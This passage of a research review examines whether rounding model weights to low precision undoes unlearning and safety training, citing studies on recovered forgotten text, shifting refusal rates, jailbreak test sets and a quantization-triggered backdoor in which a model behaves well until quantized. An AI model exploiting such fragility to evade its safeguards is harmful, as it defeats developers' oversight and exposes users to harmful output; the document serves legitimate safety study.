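The other main evidence comes from machine unlearning, in which a developer trains a finished model to forget particular material, such as a copyrighted book or private data. The material to remove is called the forget set, and a retain set represents what the model should still know. Developers keep the updates small because large ones damage the rest of the model.

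In October 2024, Zhang, Wang and colleagues reported in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* that rounding could bring the forgotten material back. They used two 7-billion-parameter models from MUSE, an unlearning benchmark. Its developers had fine-tuned one on BBC news articles and the other on the Harry Potter novels, neither of which was in the models' pretraining data.

The team tested two unlearning methods. Gradient ascent runs ordinary training in reverse, which makes the text in the forget set less likely. Negative preference optimization (NPO) adapts DPO and treats that text as the worse answer. The team used each method alone and with one of two constraints that protect the retain set. One constraint continues ordinary training on the retain set, and the other penalizes the model when its predictions on that set drift from the original model's. After unlearning,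 the team rounded the models to 8-bit and 4-bit integers.

To test verbatim recall, the researchers gave a model the start of a passage and scored from 0 to 100 how closely its continuation matched the real one. They scored answers to questions about the forget set and the retain set in the same way. Across the methods with a constraint, the unlearned models kept on average 21 percent of the material they were meant to forget, and 83 percent after 4-bit rounding. Rounding to 8 bits changed little.

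| Harry Potter model | Verbatim recall, full precision | Verbatim recall, 4-bit | Retained knowledge, full precision | Retained knowledge, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8 | 85.3 | 66.9 | 50.5 |
| Gradient ascent with drift penalty | 13.0 | 75.6 | 33.7 | 51.3 |
| NPO with drift penalty | 12.4 | 70.9 | 35.1 | 50.4 |
| Never trained on the novels | 14.3 | 13.6 | 74.5 | 62.0 |

The scores on retained knowledge are the best evidence that the models moved back toward the original. Rounding normally makes a model worse, and it lowered the original's score by 16 points. But it raised both unlearned models' scores to within a point of the rounded original's, which random damage would be very unlikely to do. GPTQ and AWQ, which use sample text to reduce the effect of rounding, gave almost the same results as round-to-nearest on the news articles.

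*Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share of knowledge retained on the news articles rose from about 13 percent to about 54 percent after 4-bit rounding. This is not an independent replication, because its baseline scores match the 2024 results to the decimal. The percentages are the average verbatim scores of the four constrained methods divided by the original model's 58.4. A model that never saw the articles scores 20.8 on the same test, or 36 percent of the original, because some continuations are easy to guess, and it scores 32 percent after rounding. The recovery on the news articles is therefore real but smaller than it looks, and the Harry Potter results are much clearer.

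Mishra and Mehreen (2026), in *QUAIL*, reran one of the news experiments, using gradient ascent with continued training on the retain set. Rounding the unlearned model to 4 bits raised its verbatim recall from 0 to 24.4, close to the 25.0 that Zhang and colleagues had found. Unlearning had also reduced the model's score for knowledge of the retain set to 0.7. Rounding raised that score to 49.0, slightly above the 47.7 that the original model scored after rounding.

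### How many weights cross a cell boundary

Zhang and colleagues explain the recovery by the width of the cells. On an N-bit integer grid, the cells all have the same width,

Δ = max|w| / 2ᴺ⁻¹,

where max|w| is the largest weight in the group that shares a scale. In their illustration the largest weight is 200, so a cell is 25 wide at 4 bits and about 1.6 wide at 8 bits. A weight that starts at 0 has to move by 12.5 before its 4-bit value changes, but only by 0.78 before its 8-bit value does. Three common unlearning benchmarks use peak learning rates of 0.00001 or less, whereas Meta pretrained its 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model at 0.0003. If unlearning moves few weights across a boundary at 4 bits, the rounded unlearned model is almost the same as the rounded original.

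Mishra and Mehreen found that unlearning changed the weights by about 0.00003 on average and left 83 percent of them identical bit for bit. On their 4-bit grid, between 99.94 and 100 percent of the weights rounded to the same value as in the original model.

These figures fit the explanation but support it less strongly than they appear to. The calculation used a single grid for the whole model, or for each tensor, and the 4-bit cell on the model-wide grid was 0.268 wide. That is 13 times the example weight of 0.02, so nearly all the weights would round to one or two values and the model would stop working. The 4-bit model that the pair tested used much finer scales. On the same kind of grid as in the calculation, about 99 percent of weights also kept their values at 8 bits, where forgetting mostly survived in the 2024 study. The share of unchanged weights is therefore a poor guide to behaviour,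 at least when measured this way.

Ranjan, Kotevska and Polyzou (2026), in *Forgetting Only What Matters*, counted the updated weights that moved by at least half a 4-bit cell in a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. The share was 0.7 percent for gradient ascent and 0.9 percent for NPO, both with continued training on the retain set, and 5.6 percent for their own method, which updates only selected layers. But half a cell is the threshold only for weights that start exactly on a grid value. If starting positions are spread evenly, the chance of crossing is the size of the move divided by the width of the cell, so the true share of crossings could be higher. The reported figures also conflict. The the median move under their own method is given as 1.18 times half a cell, which would mean that more than half of the weights passed the threshold, rather than 5.6 percent.

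The same study found substantial recovery at 8 bits, unlike Zhang and colleagues. Gradient ascent lowered the original model's verbatim recall of made-up facts from 5.80 out of 10 to 4.24. Rounding the resulting model to 8 bits raised recall to 5.32, and rounding it to 4 bits raised recall to 5.94.

Wang and colleagues offer a different explanation. They treat rounding as a small disturbance ε to the weights W, which changes the loss to approximately

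L(W + ε) ≈ L(W) + gᵀε + ½ εᵀHε,

where g is the gradient and H the curvature. Their plots show that the loss on the forget set curves much more sharply around the unlearned model than the loss on the retain set. Forgetting would then be fragile because it holds only in a narrow region around the unlearned weights, and almost any disturbance could end it. This may be part of the story, but it does not predict where the model ends up. In the 2024 news results, three of the four constrained methods finished with verbatim scores between 33.2 and 34.1, and the rounded original scored 34.2. Such close agreement is easier to explain if most of the rounded weights are the same.

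### Larger updates, and tests with little recovery

If rounding erases updates because they are small, larger updates should survive it, and in several tests they did. Zhang and colleagues raised the learning rate tenfold, to 0.0001, and updated only the parts of the network most relevant to the forget set. With gradient ascent and the drift penalty, verbatim recall of Harry Potter was then 16.6 before 4-bit rounding and 16.4 after. At the lower learning rate, it had risen to 75.6 after rounding. With NPO and continued training on the retain set, recall stayed at 0 after rounding, whereas it had risen to 66.0 at the lower rate.

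Larger updates can damage a model's other abilities. In one model the team trained at the higher learning rate, accuracy on a test of truthfulness fell from 35.1 to 0.2 percent, and the score on a trivia test fell from 6.7 to 0. Developers use small learning rates to avoid this harm, so they have to choose between losing some general ability and risking that rounding undoes the change. Later unlearning methods try to avoid this trade-off.

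*Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues, 2026) used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices whose product is added to them. LoRA tolerates learning rates of 0.0001 and above. With NPO and the drift penalty, 4-bit rounding raised verbatim recall of Harry Potter only from 16.8 to 17.0.

But their ordinary fine-tuning runs showed almost no recovery either, though they present these runs as confirming the 2024 failure. Of the 16 scores they report for recall and knowledge of the forget sets under the constrained methods, 13 fell after 4-bit rounding, two stayed at 0 and one rose by a single point. A fall does not always rule out a return to the original model, because rounding lowers the original's scores too, and some of these models had hardly forgotten anything. On Harry Potter, however, there was clearly no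 return. After gradient ascent with the drift penalty, verbatim recall was 0 both before and after rounding, although the rounded original scored 94.8. The 2024 study had found a rise from 13.0 to 75.6 with the same method on a different 7-billion-parameter model.

Broader surveys also found no general pattern of recovery. *OpenUnlearning* (2025), which compares many unlearning methods in one framework, reports no distinctive tendency for scores to jump after 4-bit rounding. Brief retraining on the forgotten material restored it much more effectively than rounding did. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026) covers 150 unlearned models, and in many of them text-overlap scores fell after 4-bit rounding.

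The effect of rounding seems to depend heavily on the unlearning method. *LLM Unlearning via Neural Activation Redirection* (2025) describes a method that changes a model's internal activations on the forget set. Rounding to 4 bits weakened the forgetting marginally in Llama 2, had no effect in Gemma and strengthened it in Qwen2. *KUDA* (2026), which also works on internal representations, reports no consistent recovery at 8 or 4 bits. With the method in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026), forgotten knowledge partly returned on the news articles, where the score for knowledge of the forget set rose by 9.4 points to 28.8, compared with 54.3 for the rounded original.

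### How far forgetting resembles a preference or a refusal

Unlearning is a reasonable stand-in for some kinds of post-training, because both can make an answer less likely without removing it from the model. A model that refuses to explain how to make a weapon may still contain the explanation, just as an unlearned model may still contain the novel. The step sizes are also comparable, since the learning rate of 0.00001 in the 2024 experiments is about ten times the common rate for reinforcement learning on language models.

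NPO is also a close mathematical relative of preference tuning. Its loss for a passage x is

−(2/β) · log σ(−β · log(p(x)/p₀(x))),

where p is the probability that the current model gives the passage, p₀ is the original model's probability, β is a constant and σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the passage becomes less likely than it was originally, and the pressure to go further fades. The pressure in DPO also fades as the gap between the preferred answer and the worse one grows. Neither method has much reason to keep enlarging a change that already works at full precision, so both may leave changes that are only just big enough.

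However, the unlearning experiments set two goals against each other on closely related text. In the Harry Potter experiment, the forget set was the novels and the retain set was a fan encyclopedia about them. That conflict probably keeps the net change unusually small. Unlike unlearning, preference tuning supplies a better answer to move toward, and it usually draws on a wide range of prompts. None of these unlearning studies measured whether a model still refused harmful requests after rounding. The Tencent experiment is closer to ordinary post-training because it taught a new behaviour, but that behaviour was a writing style learned by supervised fine-tuning.

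In the unlearning experiments, one post-training change also mostly survived rounding. The original models learned the news articles and the novels through fine-tuning, at the same learning rate of 0.00001 that Zhang and colleagues later used to remove them. At full precision, the Harry Potter model scored 85.5 points higher on verbatim recall than a model never trained on the novels. After 4-bit rounding, it was still 71.7 points ahead. On the news articles, the lead shrank more, from 37.6 points to 15.7. So a low learning rate alone does not mean that rounding will erase what a model has learned. Fine-tuning on the novels pushed the model consistently toward one goal, which may have let the changes build up, whereas unlearning had to make the novels less likely while preserving closely related knowledge.

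## The case that the changes survive

The fine-tuned models that kept most of the Harry Potter novels after 4-bit rounding are consistent with the broader argument that post-training usually survives low precision. The argument has three premises. First, the optimizer adds up its updates in high-precision master weights, so small updates are not lost. Second, behaviour depends on many weights at once, so rounding errors in individual weights can largely cancel out. Third, when developers compare a carefully rounded copy with the original, they measure little difference in behaviour.

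### How small changes add up

In the earlier example, 150 steps of reinforcement learning moved a weight of 0.02 by 0.00015, far too little to change its FP8 value. But a network never uses that weight alone, because a linear layer adds up the products of many weights and their inputs xᵢ. If training changes each weight by dᵢ and rounding then adds an error eᵢ, the layer's output changes by

Σ dᵢxᵢ + Σ eᵢxᵢ.

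The gradient for these weights is a multiple of the input that produced it. For inputs like those in training, the terms dᵢxᵢ therefore tend to have the same sign, and their sum grows in proportion to n, the number of weights. If the rounding errors are unrelated to the input, about half push the output up and half push it down, so their sum grows only as √n.

Suppose the layer adds up 4,096 products, all the inputs have size 1, and training moves every weight by 0.00015 in the helpful direction. For an E4M3 cell of width s = 0.00195, the typical rounding error is s/√12, or about 0.00056, which is nearly four times the change in the weight. The changes add up to 0.61 but the errors to only about 0.036, so the intended effect is 17 times the noise. With an FP4 cell of 0.01, it is still about three times the noise.

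Real training is less favourable, because training on different prompts moves the same weights in different directions. The calculation also assumes that the weights start at scattered positions between grid values. If they start exactly on the grid and move less than half a cell, each rounding error equals −dᵢ, and the two sums cancel.

Even with master weights, an update can take effect late. Mahdi Nazemi and colleagues at NVIDIA (2026) report in *Closing the BF16-FP16 Convergence Speed Gap in RL Post-Training with Stochastic Rounding* that in reinforcement-learning runs with learning rates around 0.000001, BF16 needed more iterations than FP16 to reach the same reward. Stochastic rounding closed the gap, which suggests that ordinary rounding had delayed the updates rather than destroyed them.

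### Refusals in three versions of Beam

The most direct evidence on refusals comes from Beam, an open-weight model that the AI company Reflection announced in October 2026. It has 501 billion parameters and uses 23 billion for each token. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares the BF16 model with two rounded copies that Reflection did not train further.

For the FP8 copy, Reflection rounded the weights of the attention, dense and expert layers to the nearest E4M3 value, with one scale per output channel. For the NVFP4 copy, it rounded only the experts, which contain about 98 percent of the weights, judging by file sizes. It chose the scale of each 16-weight block to minimize the error in the layer's output on 1,000 long transcripts, mostly of software engineering.

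| | BF16 | FP8 | NVFP4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused or redirected | 88.9% | 89.7% | 88.5% |
| Harmless requests answered | 81.5% | 81.6% | 82.1% |
| Size of the weight files | 934 GiB | 469 GiB | about 274 GiB |

The test, Reflection's own Iris Safety Evaluations, contains 100 human-written conversations for each of 15 kinds of harm, from biological weapons to fraud. In about half of them, the user tries to get around the model's safeguards. Reflection ran every conversation three times and used a language model to classify each reply as answering, refusing or redirecting the request, for example by offering safety information instead. These labels matched the majority view of three human raters on 91.5 percent of a sample of 600 replies.

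Going by the report's description, the test includes between 1,050 and 2,250 harmful requests, so the NVFP4 copy's shortfall of 0.4 points amounts to between 4 and 9 requests. The differences were larger within single categories. The NVFP4 copy refused or redirected 88.3 percent of requests for help with illegal activities, against 91.6 percent for the BF16 model, but 98.3 percent of requests for sexual content, against 96.0 percent. Each category has at most about 150 harmful requests, so these gaps also amount to a few replies. The score could have fallen much further, since GLM-5.2, another open-weight model, refused or redirected only about 65 percent of harmful requests on the same test.

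These results are evidence against a general rule that minimizing error returns a model to its base. The refusal rate of Reflection's model hardly changed, even though Reflection chose its NVFP4 scales by minimizing error, as the Tencent team's squared-error searches did. Reflection, however, measured the error in each layer's output rather than in the weights.

The last stage of Beam's post-training used a learning rate of 0.000003, close to the usual rate for reinforcement learning. In that stage, Reflection trained one model to match the predictions of two specialized models, using the alignment model's predictions for all the safety prompts. But an earlier round of supervised fine-tuning also included alignment data, so Beam's refusals may depend on larger changes from that round.

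General ability declined slightly in the 4-bit NVFP4 copy. Across 22 benchmarks, it scored 0.45 points below the BF16 model on average, while the FP8 copy scored 0.03 points above. Reflection cautions that individual scores vary by a point or two between runs, but the NVFP4 copy did worse on 16 benchmarks and better on only 4. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 1 percent of the time.

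### Instruction following and general ability in other models

Other developers have published comparisons of instruction following, which post-training also teaches. NVIDIA rounded an intermediate version of *Nemotron 3 Ultra* with several recipes that averaged from 4.85 to 7.19 bits per weight. The score on IFBench, which checks whether answers obey explicit instructions, was 79.3 at 4.85 bits and 79.8 at 7.19. When the model did not know the right answer, it avoided giving a wrong one 54.1 percent of the time at 4.85 bits and 52.8 percent at 7.19, a difference NVIDIA attributes to chance. Only reasoning over long texts clearly suffered, with a score of 62.3 at 4.85 bits and 64.7 at 5.03, the setting NVIDIA chose.

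*K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes a family of open models, separates the effect of rounding the weights from that of rounding the activations (the model's intermediate values). It compares three versions of a 375-billion-parameter model with the same 4-bit expert weights. On IFEval, another test of instruction following, the model scored 88.7 with 4-bit activations, 90.3 with 8-bit and 91.7 with 16-bit. With 4-bit activations, its average over IFEval, a mathematics test and a coding test was 0.74 points below that of the BF16 model. With 16-bit activations, it was 0.75 points above. In this model, the 4-bit weights did no visible harm, and the small loss came from rounding the activations.

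For general ability, the results in 8 bits are especially consistent:

- Kurtić, Marques and colleagues (2025), in *“Give Me BF16 or Give Me Death”?*, ran more than 500,000 evaluations on the Llama 3.1 models and found FP8 effectively lossless.
- *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) reports 32 paired benchmarks for Evon v3.3, a 32-billion-parameter multilingual model. The FP8 copy did better on 17 and worse on 15, with an average difference of 0.06 percentage points.
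- *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* (2026), which describes a smaller NVIDIA model for text, images, video and audio, gives a median loss of less than 1 percent over 25 benchmarks for both FP8 and NVFP4.

*Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026), an outside audit of refusals in three small chat models, also found that FP8 changed the share of safe answers in English by less than one percentage point.

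Small models do worse in 4 bits. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) compares an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model with an NVFP4 copy, whose accuracy was 3.8 points lower on grade-school mathematics and 1.3 points lower on a test of general knowledge. Developers also choose which copies to release and often keep the most sensitive layers in higher precision, so the published comparisons show what careful rounding can achieve. A user who rounds a model with default settings may get a worse result.

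### Reinforcement learning with 4-bit multiplications

Training experiments test whether a model can still learn from tiny updates when the computer does most of its arithmetic in 4 bits. In *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026), Dong, Fan and colleagues trained Alibaba's open model Qwen3-8B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. They used GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several answers to each problem, here eight, and training favours those that score above the group's average.

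The learning rate was 0.000001. At the batch sizes used, fifteen passes through GSM8K's roughly 7,500 training problems make about 420 updates. Even if every update moved the example weight of 0.02 in the same direction, the weight would get only a sixth of the way to the nearer FP4 threshold.

Average reward still reached about 0.95 with NVFP4 training, the same as with BF16. This held whether the copy of the model that wrote the answers was in BF16 or FP8, although reward dipped temporarily around step 40 in one of the runs where that copy was in FP8.

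In a further run, the answers also came from an NVFP4 copy, and the reward stagnated. The 4-bit weights may not be the cause. In *miniTE* (2026), an NVFP4 run kept its reward when the trainer and the text generator did the same calculations in the same order, while a run without this matching deteriorated. There was only one run of each kind.

Dong and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 12.7 billion tokens of worked mathematics problems, at a learning rate of 0.00002. The NVFP4 run's loss rose further above the BF16 run's as the learning rate fell, but the two formats scored similarly on competition problems. Over three runs each, the NVFP4 models averaged 62.4 percent on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, compared with 60.5 percent for BF16, and 46.5 percent on the 2025 exam, compared with 47.7 percent.

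These experiments support the premise that small updates accumulate. They are weaker evidence that the result would survive if the model were released in 4 bits, because in the successful reinforcement-learning runs a higher-precision copy of the model generated the answers. The training signal was also unusually clear. A wrong answer to a mathematics problem keeps lowering the reward until the model gets it right, while a mild preference for one tone over another provides a much weaker signal.

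### What a steady average can hide

Models with equal scores can behave differently. In the GSM8K experiment, the models trained in NVFP4 wrote answers of about 400 tokens, while the BF16 model wrote answers of about 500. The training format therefore changed answer length, which the reward did not measure. Dong and colleagues suggest that NVFP4 may encourage more efficient reasoning.

A model's overall refusal rate can also stay nearly the same while the requests it refuses change. If a rounded copy began to answer 30 harmful requests out of 1,000 and refuse 26 others, its refusal rate would fall by only 0.4 points, as Beam's did. Beam's BF16 and NVFP4 versions do differ in detail, since their most likely next token was different about 3 percent of the time on software-engineering transcripts. Paired tests such as those in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*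 (2026) can detect changes in which requests are refused, because they check whether a 4-bit copy refuses the same requests as the original.

Refusal is also among the behaviours that developers train most heavily. If a model strongly favours refusing, small rounding errors will rarely change its answer, but the same errors could reverse a slight preference between two acceptable answers. Asking more questions may not average the errors out, because they are the same every time the model runs. Good scores on knowledge tests do not guarantee that refusals survive. *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026) reports that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model refused 37.3 percent of harmful medical requests at 16 bits and 30.7 percent at 4 bits, though its medical knowledge barely changed.

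Those who think rounding erases post-training can reasonably reply that a return toward the base model would push refusals in one direction, so the changes would not cancel. Beam's NVFP4 copy did refuse slightly less and answer harmless requests slightly more, as expected from a partial return to the base. But its refusal rate fell by less than half a percent of its original value, and the FP8 copy's rate rose. Changes in both directions would be a reason to test each rounded copy, but would not show that rounding had undone post-training.

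People who think the changes survive can also argue that a preference too weak to survive rounding would probably be unreliable at full precision, where a change of wording might reverse it too. Developers who care about the preference can train it more strongly. This argument is plausible for behaviour that shows up in individual answers. It is less convincing for a slight tendency across millions of conversations, which could matter in total and could fade without visibly changing scores for refusals, instruction following or mathematics.

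## The case that behaviour shifts unpredictably

Beam refused harmful requests about as often after rounding as before, but in audits of other quantized models, refusal rates have variously fallen, risen or stayed the same. One explanation is that rounding adds a particular pattern of small errors to the weights, rather than undoing post-training or leaving it intact, and that this pattern determines which way behaviour shifts. If so, two 4-bit copies of the same model can shift in opposite directions, and the number of bits will not predict either direction.

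### Audits that disagree

*Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability* (Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2025) compared three 4-bit methods on two chat models. Each version answered 1,067 sensitive questions, and a language model judged whether the answers were safe. Its verdicts matched those of human experts 92 percent of the time.

| Share of answers judged safe | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
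|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 93.1% | 84.8% |
| AWQ, 4 bits | 89.5% | 83.1% |
| QUIK, 4 bits | 93.3% | 76.4% |
| QuIP#, 4 bits | 84.4% | 79.5% |

QUIK, which leaves the most sensitive weights unrounded, was the safest method for Llama and the least safe for Mistral. A revised version of the audit covers 66 quantized variants, and still no method is consistently the safest.

*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested 51 combinations of model and format, using six models of up to about 7 billion parameters. In seven of the 11 copies made with AWQ or GPTQ, refusal of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 points while a standard measure of text quality stayed within two points of the original or improved. (When a language model judged the refusals instead, the largest change was 57 points.) Yet Q4_K_M, a roughly 4-bit format for running models on personal computers, changed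 the judged refusal rate of the same six models by at most 2.7 points, so the choice of method mattered far more than the number of bits. The two audits also differ on AWQ, which lowered Mistral 7B's rate of safe answers by 1.7 points in the first and its refusal rate by 15.9 points in the second, though the audits used different questions.

*Quantization Undoes Alignment* (Rath and Maliakkal, 2026), a third audit, concludes that rounding returns a model to its earlier behaviour. It tested three models of 4 to 7 billion parameters on 12,148 questions involving people of different ages, religions and other groups. The accompanying text never contained enough information to answer the question, so the right answer was always "unknown". Each model answered every question five times at each of five precisions.

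Rath and Maliakkal then looked at the questions on which a model had never chosen the stereotyped answer at 16 bits. At 8 bits, the models chose it at least once on 0.1 to 0.9 percent of these questions. The share rose to 2.2 to 5.6 percent at 4 bits, and to 6.0 to 21.1 percent at 3 bits. Perplexity rose by only 2.8 to 10.5 percent at 4 bits, so it was a poor warning sign. In the abstract, they report a rise of under 3 percent, which is true of only one of the models. They argue that instruction tuning had taught the models to withhold judgement, and that rounding made them revert to associations from pretraining.

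But rounding also removed stereotyped answers. On questions where the models had nearly always given the stereotyped answer at 16 bits, its share fell from 96 percent to 71 percent at 3 bits. On questions that had drawn no stereotyped answers at 16 bits, the share rose to only about 13 percent. The total number of stereotyped answers still went up because the second group of questions was almost five times as large. Rounding therefore changed a larger proportion of the stereotyped answers than of the unbiased ones, which does not fit a simple return to older associations. The pair also did not test the pretrained versions of the models, so they could not check whether rounding had moved the models back toward those versions.

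### Changes that cancel in the average

Many answers change under any disturbance, so a study of rounding needs a way to tell a real shift from ordinary instability. Ege Kaya of the University of British Columbia provided one in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*. The study covers three chat models of 3 to 4 billion parameters (Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B). In the first test, each model received 562 harmful requests with the first few words of a compliant reply already written. A larger language model then judged whether the rest of the reply did what the request asked.

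Kaya first compared the originals with 8-bit copies, which predicted ordinary text almost exactly as well. The models always chose the most likely next token, and running the same weights twice produced identical replies. But only 7 to 35 percent of the 8-bit replies matched the originals token for token, and the judge's verdict changed on 3 to 10 percent of requests. The overall rate of compliance changed by at most 1.2 points, well within what chance would produce.

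Kaya attributes the changed verdicts to replies that were close to the boundary between complying and refusing. A tiny numerical difference can change an early token in such a reply, which then changes the text that follows. These changes go in both directions, with some replies becoming compliant and others ceasing to be.

These changes mostly cancel out in the overall rate unless rounding causes more changes in one direction than the other. With the 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5-3B, 68 replies became compliant and 33 stopped being compliant, a split so uneven that it would very rarely happen by chance. The verdict therefore changed on 18 percent of requests, while compliance rose by only 6.2 points.

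Counting only the changed verdicts is misleading, because random sampling changed about as many in Kaya's test as the switch to 4-bit did. When Kaya ran the 16-bit Llama model with some randomness in its word choice, as is normal for deployed chat models, two runs disagreed on 18.9 percent of requests. A 16-bit run and a 4-bit run disagreed on 19.4 percent.

### Two models that moved in opposite directions

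Qwen2.5-3B's compliance rose from 18.0 to 24.2 percent. Kaya's own blind labels showed a larger increase of 19.4 points, with a margin of error from 6 to 33 points. Kaya and the judge disagreed mostly about replies that the study's length limit had cut off just as they began to comply. Kaya usually counted these as harmful, while the judge often did not. Neither of the other models shifted significantly in this test.

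A second test used 400 requests written to get around a model's safeguards, and here the models began their own replies. The 4-bit copy of Llama-3.2-3B complied about 35 percent of the time, 10.3 percentage points less than the original. Its 8-bit copy showed no significant difference. Kaya had noticed the drop on a separate set of 200 requests and predicted its direction before running this test. Qwen2.5-3B did not shift significantly this time, and a small rise in Qwen3-4B was not significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

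Llama also refused more of the harmless requests written in the same unusual style, 15.2 percent compared with 9.5, so it had not become better at recognizing harm. Its refusals of plainly worded harmless requests hardly changed. The comparison on harmless requests in the unusual style was exploratory, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

Post-training adds refusal, so a return toward the base model should have made Llama more compliant. General damage is not a good explanation either, because Llama had the largest shift of the three models but lost the least ability to predict text at 4 bits. The increase in Qwen2.5-3B could still be a partial return to its base model, because the study did not compare the rounding errors with the weight changes from post-training.

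### The same error, shuffled, reversed and rescaled

A 4-bit copy is the original model plus a rounding error. If W stands for the original weights and Q(W) for the rounded ones, the error is

E = Q(W) − W.

To test whether the pattern of this error matters or only its size, Kaya built 16-bit models with weights W + aE. With a = 1, the model has the same weights as the 4-bit copy, and it reproduced both shifts. With a = −1, every error has the same size but the opposite sign. In other versions, Kaya halved or doubled the errors, shuffled them among neighbouring weights, or replaced them with random noise of the same overall size. The table gives the change in compliance, in percentage points, for each model on the test where it had shifted.

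| Change to the weights | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary 4-bit rounding | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Half the error | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Twice the error | +10.7 | −17.8 |
| Reversed error | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Shuffled error, three versions | +2.7, −1.8, +0.9 | −7.3, −1.0, −6.0 |
| Random noise, three versions | +2.0, +1.1, −2.5 | +6.5, +0.3, +0.8 |
| MXFP4 | −0.7 | −16.0 |
| AWQ | +4.8 | +1.0 |
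| Q4_K_M | −1.2 | +2.5 |

A short calculation shows why the reversed error is such a useful test. If the compliance rate varies smoothly with the weights, a small error changes it by approximately

a · gᵀE + ½a² · EᵀHE,

where g and H are now the gradient and curvature of the compliance rate. The first term changes sign when the error does. The second term does not, so it captures any tendency to move the same way whichever sign the error has. Half the difference between the ordinary and reversed results isolates the first term, and half their sum isolates the second.

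For Qwen2.5-3B, this gives +4.6 points for the first term and +1.6 for the second. For Llama, it gives −7.0 and −3.3. Most of each shift therefore came from the first term, which depends on the direction of the error. The results for half and double errors are consistent with this, as the shifts grew roughly in proportion to the error. Neither result with the error reversed is clearly different from zero, but each is clearly different from the ordinary 4-bit result.

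Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Fragile*, argue instead that almost any small disturbance can weaken safety training. They suggest that training leaves a sharp boundary between refusing and complying, and that random noise in the weights easily pushes a model across it. That would make the second term large and positive in every model. Kaya's six random versions of each model offer little support for this when the noise is the size of a 4-bit rounding error. Compliance changed by an average of +0.4 points in Qwen2.5-3B and −1.1 in Llama, neither clearly different from zero. Both views could be right if general weakening needs larger noise, because the second term grows with the square of the error and the first only in proportion to it.

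Individual versions varied considerably around these averages, however. One random version of Llama complied 6.5 points more often than the original, and one shuffled version complied 7.3 points less often. Together, the three shuffled versions changed Llama's compliance about half as much as real rounding did, so part of the shift from real rounding may come from something other than the exact position of each error. Six random versions are also too few to show how unusual the real shifts are.

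The last three rows of the table show that the number of bits is a poor guide to how behaviour will change. MXFP4 damaged both models' text predictions more than the other working 4-bit versions did, yet it left Qwen2.5-3B's compliance almost unchanged and reduced Llama's by 16 points. AWQ reproduced the shift in Qwen2.5-3B but not the one in Llama. Q4_K_M caused no significant shift in either model, although it changed the verdict on 15.8 percent of requests for Qwen2.5-3B and 11.5 percent for Llama. Perplexity can also miss a change in behaviour. The version of Llama with half the error predicted text almost as well as the original but complied 5.8 points less often.

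Examining the models' internal activations did not make the shifts much easier to predict. In many chat models, researchers have found a direction in the activations that separates refusing from complying. The 4-bit error moved both models along this direction as their behaviour suggested, but it also moved several versions whose behaviour had not changed. Kadadekar found that the refusal direction stayed almost the same in every AWQ and GPTQ copy examined, including those that had lost most of their refusals, with a cosine similarity above 0.97.

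These results show that the shifts are unpredictable only in the sense that nothing Kaya measured, including the number of bits, perplexity and the refusal direction, identified in advance which copies would shift. Rounding is deterministic, so the same model and method will give the same shift every time. An attacker can exploit this dependence on rounding by building a model that behaves well at full precision and badly once someone quantizes it.

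### A preference for pandas

Refusal comes from extensive training, and the study of three chat models could not isolate the weight changes behind it. In *Audit at the Precision You Deploy*, Masud and Shefa (2026) instead studied a small behaviour they had added through subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from training data that never mentions it.

Masud and Shefa told one copy of Qwen2.5-7B, the teacher, to prefer pandas and had it continue lists of numbers. They kept only the clean lists and trained two further copies, the students, on 7,500 of them. Two control models learned from lists written by a teacher with no such instruction. They then asked every model for its favourite animal in 50 ways and recorded the probability of "panda". The probability was 53 and 56 percent for the two students and about 17 percent for the controls.

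Rounding can change a model's answers about animals even if it never learned the preference, so the pair measured the gap between students and controls. They define the strength of the preference in a given format as

R = (P_student − P_control in that format) / (P_student − P_control at 16 bits),

where P is the probability of "panda". An R of 1 means that rounding left the preference as strong as before.

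One study compared two common 4-bit methods, HQQ and NF4. HQQ rounds weights to evenly spaced values, while NF4's values are closer together near zero, where most weights are. Both methods rounded the same layers in groups of 64 weights, and their rounding errors differed in size by only about 4 percent.

| | "Panda", students | "Panda", controls | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 53.1% and 55.8% | 17.3% | 1 |
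| HQQ, 8 bits | 56.5% and 56.9% | 17.1% | 1.10 and 1.03 |
| HQQ, 4 bits | 60.9% and 66.9% | 16.9% | 1.23 and 1.30 |
| NF4, 4 bits | 27.9% and 29.5% | 18.1% | 0.27 and 0.30 |

One method made the preference about 1.3 times as strong, and the other reduced it to about 0.3 times its original strength. The arrangement of the errors seems responsible, as in Kaya's experiments. When Masud and Shefa shuffled HQQ's errors within each group of 64 weights, one arrangement raised R to between 1.5 and 1.6 and another lowered it to between 0.2 and 0.3. The controls changed by less than two points under both arrangements.

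NF4 had not erased the weight delta. Call a student's delta d, and the delta after rounding both the student and the original model d_Q. The pair measured how much of the delta remained along its original direction as

⟨d_Q, d⟩ / ⟨d, d⟩,

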